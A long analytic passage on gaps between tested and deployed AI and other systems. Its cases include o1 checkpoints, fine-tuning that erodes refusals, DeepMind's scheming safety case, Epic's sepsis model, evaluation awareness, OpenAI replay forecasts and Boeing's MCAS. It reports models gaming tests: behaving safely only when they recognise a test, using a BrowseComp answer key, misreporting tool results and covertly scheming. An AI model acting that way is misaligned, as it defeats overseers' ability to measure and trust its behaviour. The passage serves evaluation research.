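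Some of Zvi's other guesses were wrong. He assumed that the refusal tests had also used the weaker version, and that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had probably received the final model. According to the updated card, the refusal tests used the release version and METR had an earlier checkpoint. Publishing a list of checkpoints on 5 December would have prevented these mistakes. Zvi had asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer.

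OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model rated "medium" or below, so the mismatch would have affected the decision to release o1 only if the released version deserved a higher rating than that. OpenAI had rated o1 "low" for cybersecurity, so a released version that was somewhat better at hacking could have moved up to "medium" without changing the decision. There was less room for chemical and biological threats, where o1 was already at "medium". Zvi thought it quite possible that o1 deserved "medium" in more categories but would have been surprised by a "high", which seems a fair reading of the scores.

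A developer can legitimately test an earlier version and leave a margin for later improvement. To justify the margin, it needs an estimate of how much the later training could raise the scores, and the card gives none. The hacking test had a little over a hundred challenges, and OpenAI could have obtained an estimate by rerunning some of them on the release version.

The updated card is also inconsistent about which model was used in one set of tests. It lists the tests of o1's written reasoning among those run on the release version, but OpenAI writes that the answers came from o1-preview when describing how a monitor checked that reasoning for deception. The card then gives the result, 0.17 per cent flagged as deceptive, as a figure for o1.

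OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, for a later reasoning model, lists the versions tested, one of which is again a near-final checkpoint. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* and the other audit described earlier both found that naming the tested checkpoints had not become general practice by 2026.

Outside testers are in a weak position to insist on testing the final version of a model. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that they depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and have little time to test before a release.

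### Fine-tuning after the tests

A customer can also change the weights by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its medicines assistant on 5,000 questions that its pharmacists have answered well. The examples are harmless, but none of them shows a refusal. Training on them makes the model more likely to answer these questions directly. If the model represents a request for a poison in much the same way as a question about an overdose, it may also become more likely to answer the request for a poison.

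The hospital can't work out from the examples whether that will happen, because it depends on the overlaps inside the particular model. It can't find out from the developer's safety report either, because the developer never had the fine-tuned version. Refusals can be fragile, and some small models lost most of theirs through quantisation alone.

OpenAI's figures for o1 give some idea of how unevenly further training can affect refusals. The company gave o1-preview and the released o1 the same difficult harmful requests and counted the answers that were safe under its policy.

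| Type of request | Safe answers, o1-preview (per cent) | Safe answers, o1 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.1 | 87.9 |
| Sexual exploitation | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 96.1 | 86.6 |
| All requests | 93.4 | 92 |

The overall figure fell by just over a point, but unsafe answers about non-violent wrongdoing rose from 3.9 to 13.4 per cent. The new model also refused more harmless questions, so it had not simply become more permissive. On a set of innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), wrongful refusals rose from 2.4 to 6 per cent.

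The table shows that a stable average can hide a large change in one type of request. It can't show how large an effect the hospital should expect, because the change from o1-preview to o1 was much bigger than a hospital's fine-tuning and OpenAI does not give the number of requests of each type.

The same card indicates how much a model's safety can depend on the last stages of training. OpenAI kept research versions of its models that had not had the additional safety training. On its standard set of requests about sexual exploitation, the research version of o1-preview gave safe answers 57 per cent of the time and the public version 97 per cent. On extremist propaganda, both gave safe answers every time. If later training undid the additional safety training, a tester who used only the propaganda requests would not notice.

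The hospital should therefore run a paired test on refusals after fine-tuning and count the results separately for each type of request. If it sends 300 requests of one type to both versions and finds no new unsafe answer, the rule used for the cart limits *d* to about 1 per cent for that type. If it divides the 300 requests equally among six types, the limit for each type rises to 6 per cent, because each has only 50 requests. The test should also include ordinary clinical questions that sound alarming, since nurses will ask many more of those than harmful ones.

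### Systems that learn in use

Once fine-tuning ends, the hospital has a fixed model to test. In a system with *continual learning*, the weights keep changing while people use it, so there is no final version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current safety evaluation practices would fail for such systems, because testers examine one version of the model and people then use later ones.

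The essay illustrates the argument with CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant. CodeBot passes its tests and goes into service, where its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The essay describes three ways CodeBot might drift over six months.

- CodeBot talks to security researchers who discuss software vulnerabilities for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
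- Users object when CodeBot refuses a request. Most have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from their satisfaction refuses less and less often.
- CodeBot comes to recognise the style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously during one than it does in ordinary use.

All three are hypothetical, and the essay does not measure how fast any of them would happen. The second needs the fewest assumptions, because it requires only that the model learns from user satisfaction and that users dislike being refused. The third requires something in the model's experience to reward caution in tests but not elsewhere. Frequent testing could do this, as the essay acknowledges, because a model that learns from everything it meets will also learn from its tests.

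According to the essay, continual learning at scale is some way off for the most advanced models. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues similarly write, in a position paper on evaluating systems that continue to learn, that memory features are already widely used, while researchers are still working on changing weights after release.

Memory is a problem for safety evidence because it can change how an assistant responds after it has been tested. Suppose a consultant tells the hospital's assistant that she approves doses above the usual limit for her patients, and the assistant stores this as a general note. A month later, it recommends a high dose to a nurse on another ward. The weights are exactly those in the safety report, but the assistant in the report had no such note. The Oxford essay treats memory as a separate and lesser problem because it is easier to correct than weights. An assistant's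 owner can delete a harmful note or retrieved document once somebody finds it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Shared memory can also carry a change from one copy of a model to another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a theoretical post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that goals and values could spread this way. If all the wards share one memory, one bad note could reach every nurse, and a test of a fresh copy with an empty memory would miss it.

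The Oxford essay lists several possible remedies, none of them fully developed. Operators could log what a system learns, confine learning to parts of the network that don't control safety, or give regulators continuous access. They could also set a limit on how far the system may drift from its tested state, and retest it if it exceeds that limit.

A drift limit works only if the operator compares the current system with the one that was tested. Suppose the operator instead compares each night's version with the previous night's, and confirms each time that no more than 1 in 10,000 answers has become unsafe. Any answer that was safe at the start and is unsafe now must have changed on some night, so the nightly limits add up. After 180 nights they allow 180 in 10,000, or nearly 2 per cent, even though every comparison passed. The true figure may be far lower, but the nightly comparisons can't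 establish that.

The essay also raises the hope that researchers could monitor whether the mechanisms that produce refusals inside a model are still intact. This would take less work than repeated testing and might give earlier warning, but the tools for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns don't yet exist. Kadadekar's quantised models are a reason for caution, because monitoring only their internal direction for refusing would not have revealed that the refusals had stopped.

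### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A developer that releases new versions every few months might try to make one safety case cover several of them. Google DeepMind did this in a safety case that it published in May 2025 and applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They worked mainly from public documents, and their only contact with DeepMind was a clarification of the main claim and an invitation to comment on a draft.

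According to the reviewers, DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming even if it tried. That would require both *stealth* (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) at the level of the most skilled humans, and *situational awareness* (a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running). DeepMind tested both abilities with tasks that stand in for real scheming, and concluded that the model was not capable enough to cause such harm. It expects this conclusion to hold for the near future, including for "immediate successors" within four months.

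The reviewers praised DeepMind's claim for being clear and for avoiding the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good. They also praised DeepMind for laying out its argument openly, publishing its tests and listing several of the argument's weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues call the argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing an advanced model, and they describe the gaps they found as typical of the field.

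One gap in the case is its unclear scope. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the weights alone, the weights with a harness, or the whole system, including tools, memory, monitors and people. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They drew up their own model of the system with eleven components, including the memory, the tools, the safety monitors and the person who approves the work. They concluded that DeepMind's tests had examined only one component, the language model.

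The boundary between the model and the rest of the system matters because other components can supply what the model lacks. A system prompt can include where the model is running, and a memory can accumulate such facts over many sessions. Most of DeepMind's awareness tests lasted a single session. Nine of the eleven also shared one basic design, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model does not reliably behave in the ways tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use.

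DeepMind leaves a margin for later versions by setting an alert threshold below each capability level it regards as critical, according to the reviewers' account of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level.

Suppose the alert threshold is 60 points and the critical level is 80. A model just below 60 passes. Its successors will stay below 80 if they gain no more than 20 points before the next tests and the first score did not understate what the model could do. The plan is reasonable in principle, since no developer can run every test on every version, but it needs evidence for both conditions.

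The reviewers worry most about the first condition. DeepMind is trying to make its models better at planning, at understanding people and at understanding their own situation, because customers value these abilities, but they are also among the abilities that would make scheming possible. The safety case thus depends on slow growth in abilities that DeepMind is working to improve. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

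In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that developers can meet either condition with present methods. They argue that tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but can't put an upper limit on its abilities or reliably forecast those of future models. METR's work on o1 supports the point about upper limits. With a simple harness, o1 scored below a model that was already public. After METR adapted the harness, without any change to the model's weights, o1 scored about as well as people given two hours for each task. Even then, METR judged that about 70 per cent of the remaining failures had probably spurious causes, such as misused tools. A wide margin can allow for such errors only if the developer has some idea of their size.

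Barrett and colleagues argue more generally that developers keep updating their models between major releases, so evidence for one version gives "no guarantee" for the next unless developers control changes and repeat tests. They cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration update to a security program crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although the base product had already been validated.

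"No guarantee" is fair, but the old results aren't necessarily worthless. If DeepMind ran a paired test and found that a successor behaved almost identically on the stealth tasks, the earlier results would be good evidence of the successor's performance on those tasks. A change-impact analysis, which works out what a change could affect, would help DeepMind choose which tasks to repeat. Without either the test or the analysis, the case for the successor depends on the assumption about growth.

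Reviewers of such a case also have little time. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, so a team that began on the day of publication would have finished with one of the four months left. Their review came out in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case.

It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on a release or wrote it as research. Its safety framework requires an acceptable assessment of critical capabilities before any external release, and the model card cites the safety case. But the framework also calls its approach to misalignment, the category that includes scheming, exploratory. The reviewers could not establish which was true, and they applied the stricter standard suited to a release decision. If the case was research, some of their criticisms are weaker, such as the complaint that DeepMind published no log of hazards and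 set no numerical targets for risk. The criticism of the assumption about later models applies either way, because that assumption appears in the model card for a product that DeepMind released.

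## Test conditions that differ from use

A system's behavior depends on its inputs and surroundings, so a configuration that passes a test can still fail in use if either differs. A developer could therefore mislead customers by publishing its test results, even if it deploys exactly the model, prompts and filters it tested.

### The Epic sepsis model

One well-documented example is a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

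Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and reported an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

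Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. With the alert set to a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group that an alert could have helped most. A hospital can change the threshold to trade missed cases against false alarms, but the AUC already accounts for every threshold.

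Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap on two choices in the model's development, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Epic's sample was ten times the size of Michigan's, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gap.

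If a patient develops sepsis at noon and a doctor notices at six, Epic's dating counts a high score at five as an early warning, although the patient has already been ill for five hours. If nobody ever notices, the patient counts as free of sepsis, and a low score counts as correct. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health agencies and discarded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two teams had defined sepsis differently. But a hospital installs such a model to find sepsis that its staff have overlooked, and Epic's test was poorly suited to measuring that.

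*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the first version of the sepsis model, in which its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. That version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, so the variation must have come from the patients, the local records and how researchers measured success.

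### A better model with the same problem

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so its figures held up well. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

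Even so, a hospital can't just adopt another hospital's settings. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed a larger share of its cases than Emory did. All four health systems had also trained the model on their own records, so they were using four different configurations. The study can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the patients.

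The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If the model gives them no useful warning, a threshold that detects 60 per cent of the remaining cases detects only about 42 per cent of all cases.

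Testing a model in live use can also distort the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert could look correct partly because of the orders it prompted. It is somewhat reassuring that Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version was introduced.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this difficulty at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, by running the second version silently on 198,494 encounters. They stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. However, a silent test can't show whether staff would respond usefully to alerts, because they don't see any.

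The AUC for the same patients and scores was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including these easy cases raises the overall figure. A hospital that wants alerts for its admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

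Neither 2026 study measured whether the model saved lives. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes between evaluating a learned model and evaluating the whole system in the setting where people use it. It concludes that methods for evaluating the whole system are "largely a green field".

### A test environment that was not isolated

To study a model's dangerous abilities without harming anyone, testers build an environment that resembles the outside world but should have no connection to it. They argue that the test is safe because nothing the model does will have effects outside that environment.

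In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The tests were safe only if the models were isolated, and nobody had verified that they were. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it tested the linen cart's emergency braking in a corridor it believed was closed, without checking the far door. A visitor could walk in and be hurt, even if the test plan was sound for an empty corridor.

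Test results are harder to interpret when testers mistake a real target for a simulated one. They will record a harmful action as something the model does in simulations. But the action may be evidence of how the model treats real organisations, or the model may have responded to signs that it was in an exercise. The testers can't tell which without an accurate description of the environment.

"Test what you use" also applies to the test environment, because it has its own configuration. Engineers should check the isolation in the exact set-up they plan to use before running the model, and again after any change. They also need a way to detect and stop activity that leaves the environment, in case the check missed something.

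### Evaluation awareness

A language model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and the term need not imply anything about consciousness. This recognition undermines safety evidence when the model's behaviour depends on cues that suggest a test.

Suppose the hospital tests its medicines assistant with numbered questions in complete sentences, each with one right answer, and the assistant admits uncertainty whenever it should. On the wards, nurses type half-sentences full of abbreviations, and the assistant guesses more often. The weights, system prompt and filters are the same in the test and on the wards, so matching the configurations more closely won't help. A paired test on the numbered questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because both copies would receive the same cues and behave equally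 well.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, May 2026) argues that evaluation contexts have become inputs to a model's behaviour. The context includes the system prompt, the question format, the tools and any other clue to the setting. The paper contains no new measurements and relies on published reports from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute.

According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming tasks), 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations. So the models represent tests differently from real conversations, but Anthropic did not measure whether they also behave differently.

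Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less. This is stronger evidence than the BrowseComp case because the researchers changed the model's recognition of the test directly.

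Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a measure called the *evaluation differential*, which is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts like ordinary use, with the same model, tasks and scoring. If an assistant hides a mistake in 5 per cent of test runs and 25 per cent of equivalent ordinary runs, the differential is −20 percentage points. A developer who had promised a rate of no more than 10 per cent would pass the test even though the assistant exceeds that limit in ordinary use.

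An average score can't show whether a model behaves differently in test-like and ordinary contexts. One model might behave safely in every test-like context and never in an ordinary one, while another behaves safely half the time in both. If a benchmark draws equally on the two kinds of context, both models score 50 per cent. Many benchmarks are even less informative because they contain only test-like contexts, and so provide no direct evidence about behaviour in ordinary ones.

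The proposed remedy is to limit the claim according to what testers know about the differential. Applied to the hospital's assistant, the categories work like this:

| Category | Claim about the assistant | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | It is able to recommend a dangerous dose | The claim stands for the tested conditions, since one example proves it |
| Degraded | It gives a wrong dose in 2 per cent of answers | A range at best, if testers know the direction of the differential |
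| Inverted | It hides its mistakes in no more than 10 per cent of cases | Nothing about ordinary use, if the differential would carry the rate past 10 per cent |
| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | A weakened claim until somebody can |

An upper limit from testing can also remain valid if the test conditions make the bad behaviour more likely than ordinary use does. The reasoning is the same as for a deliberately worse stand-in, except that the conditions are worse instead of the system.

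To put a claim in a category, an auditor writes it down precisely, then runs the same tasks again in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The auditor removes suspected cues one at a time to see which affect the model's behaviour. The final report prints the developer's claim beside the restricted version. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this procedure TRACE and apply it to the published cases. They conclude that the BrowseComp score shows an ability but not how well the model would do at ordinary research. They classify the coding results as undetermined for SWE-bench and possibly inverted for destructive actions. They also find that at least part of the reduction in covert behaviour that OpenAI and Apollo achieved in tests depended on the model recognising the test, so the result can't establish an equal reduction in use.

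These classifications are cautious and seem right, but nobody has yet used the procedure to measure a differential. The hardest step is building contexts that resemble real use. If the model picks up a cue that the auditor overlooked, it can recognize the supposedly ordinary runs as tests too, and the measured differential will probably be too small. Vishwarupe and colleagues also warn that a developer who alone decides what counts as ordinary use could choose conditions that suit its claims, so they want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice.

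### Replaying real conversations

Developers can draw realistic contexts from the conversations people have already had with their products. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes a method that uses these conversations. It doesn't cite the May paper, but its method could supply the realistic contexts that TRACE needs.

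The researchers take a conversation between a user and the previous model, remove identifying details and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of misbehaviour across many conversations becomes the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same grader checks real replies, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the actual rate.

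The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and API traffic, so it would not represent the hospital's assistant, which reaches its model through the API.

The replays looked much less like tests to the model than conventional tests did. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read records of the model's behaviour and judged whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 99 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real use and 5.1 per cent of those from replays. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. The profile term *v* in the earlier ceiling is therefore at least 0.93 for the conventional tests, which makes the ceiling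 useless.

The detector could identify tests far more often than GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. GPT-5.2 mentioned this in 27 per cent of runs in a group of tests for scheming, and nearly all of those runs came from one test. The rate was 0.018 per cent in real use and 0.007 per cent in replays. A model's ability to spot a test when asked is therefore a poor guide to how often it raises the idea unprompted, and neither measures how much its behaviour changes.

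### How accurate the forecasts were

The main trial used GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The comparison was therefore blind, but the revised forecasts came too late to inform OpenAI's decision about whether to release the model.

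Some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, were as follows.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False statements about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Facts the model's own reasoning indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
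| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were impressive, especially the one that false statements about tools would triple. The last two were wrong about both the direction and the size of the change. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was forecast to nearly disappear but tripled, making it 21 times as common as predicted. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and 7 too high, and underestimates are more worrying in a safety forecast.

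The replays did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted 7. However, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gave a closer estimate than the replays in 9 of 20 categories, and the replays were no better on the study's overall score. In the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are where a developer most needs a warning, the replays were closer in 8.

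To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Some rates still differed greatly from those in real use, so the replay environment must have differed from the live service. The researchers suspect the cause was the software that generated the replies, which was not the software ChatGPT used, and say they have since fixed this. If the replay environment had matched the live service exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the worst forecasts came mainly from the mismatch between the two.

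Use also changes while a model is in service. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. Changes in what people asked or updates to the system prompt could explain this, and the study can't separate the two. The result still suggests that developers should replay recent conversations, since older ones may no longer resemble current use.

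Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64 per cent of the time about which of two models would do better. An independent auditor could use such data to get a rough warning, but not to estimate a rate reliably.

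### Rare harms and tools

Replays can reveal only the failures that occur in the replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for that, but have not yet shown that this works for replays.

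A larger sample of old conversations won't help if the new model can do something its predecessor could not. Few people ask for help that they know a model can't give, so the old conversations may contain no request that would reveal the new ability. Developers still need red teams to look for dangerous abilities, even if the model recognises that it is being tested. Replays are better for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter a known problem.

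Tool use is also hard to reproduce in a test, because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other programs in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

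The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra material and 49.5 per cent with all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may have missed its mistakes, and the sample included only sessions for which the full state of the code was available. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but no observed rates to compare them with. The realism is promising, but it is still unknown whether it leads to accurate forecasts for agents.

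## Two accidents in which the assessed system was not the one in use

In aviation and on the roads, people may die before anyone responds to a mismatch between the safety assessment and the system in use, whereas a chatbot's developer can usually correct the model after release if a forecast about it proves wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Boeing and Uber both relied on people to step in when the automation failed, but had changed their systems in ways that made this harder.

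### What MCAS did

The MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount these engines higher and further forward, where they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. This increased the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it, but certification rules require the force to change smoothly.

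According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then settled on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots move the same surface to *trim* an aircraft, which means setting it to hold its course without constant pressure on the column.

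The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the inquiries into both crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) explains how MCAS worked in the aircraft Boeing first delivered. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and when the angle fell, it moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

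The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, the pilots would bring it back up, and five seconds later MCAS would push it down again. This would continue until the pilots extended the flaps or cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

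Boeing originally intended MCAS for high speeds and limited it to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March the programme's leaders approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021), a review for a safety engineering newsletter, reports that the larger limit applied only at low speeds and fell to about 0.6 degrees as the aircraft went faster.

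The stabiliser can move a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction. At 2.5 degrees per activation, two uncorrected activations would move it to its limit. At 0.6 degrees, it would have taken about eight. The change therefore gave a confused crew much less time to respond.

The conditions for activation also changed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing originally designed MCAS to activate only when both the angle of attack and the G-force exceeded set thresholds. An aircraft reaches that G-force in a hard manoeuvre. The NTSB lists no G-force condition for the delivered version, so a false angle-of-attack reading could activate it in ordinary flight.

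### How the hazard rating limited the analysis

Aircraft makers rate each hazard by its severity, and the rating determines how unlikely they must show it to be.

| Rating | Expected consequence | Required probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, less control, perhaps distress on board | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 1 in 10 million |
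| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | Below 1 in a billion |

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A former Boeing engineer told the Seattle Times that a single sensor is usually reliable enough for a system with that rating (Gates, 2019, *How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing*). A "hazardous" rating would typically have required at least two sensors.

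Because of the rating, Boeing also did not carry out a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis of MCAS, two more detailed analyses that it did for the stabiliser trim system as a whole. A failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from the failure of each part to its consequences, so an engineer considering a broken angle-of-attack sensor would have had to list its effects beyond MCAS. The sensor's reading also feeds the stall warning and the calculation of airspeed and altitude, so one bad sensor would set off several alarms just when the crew had to diagnose MCAS.

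Boeing found one situation in normal service that deserved a higher rating. An unintended MCAS activation during an extreme banked turn at high speed would be "hazardous". Boeing argued that an airliner had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in such a turn and that MCAS had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. Multiplying the two gives less than 1 in 100 million, which meets the requirement for a hazardous failure without a second sensor. Gates reports in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* that the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, called this discounting non-standard. Boeing replied that it had used an accepted method.

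Multiplying the two probabilities is correct if the events are independent. An FAA engineer objected that engineers normally assume the difficult condition and ask how likely the failure is under it. They assume ice around an engine, for instance, because some aircraft in a fleet will certainly meet it. The multiplication also made the case for the single-sensor design depend on two estimates instead of one.

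Boeing also used evidence from a different aircraft. It told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, that MCAS was not "new and novel" because a version already existed on the KC-46, a military tanker based on Boeing's 767. The FAA would have examined a new and novel system more closely. But the tanker's MCAS compared two sensors, acted only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the column. When reporters later asked why the MAX lacked a second sensor input, Boeing replied that the two systems were so different that they had little in common except the name. If so, the tanker's record was weak evidence about the MAX.

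### The tests behind the rating

Boeing based its "major" rating partly on flight simulator tests. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and test pilots had to respond. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and recovered by pulling back on it, without needing to cut power to the stabiliser.

The engineers caused the movement directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not face the other warnings a failed sensor would have triggered. These included the *stick shaker*, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing also did not simulate repeated activations. The tests were a reasonable way to find out whether a pilot could overcome one movement of the stabiliser, but not whether a crew could work out what was wrong.

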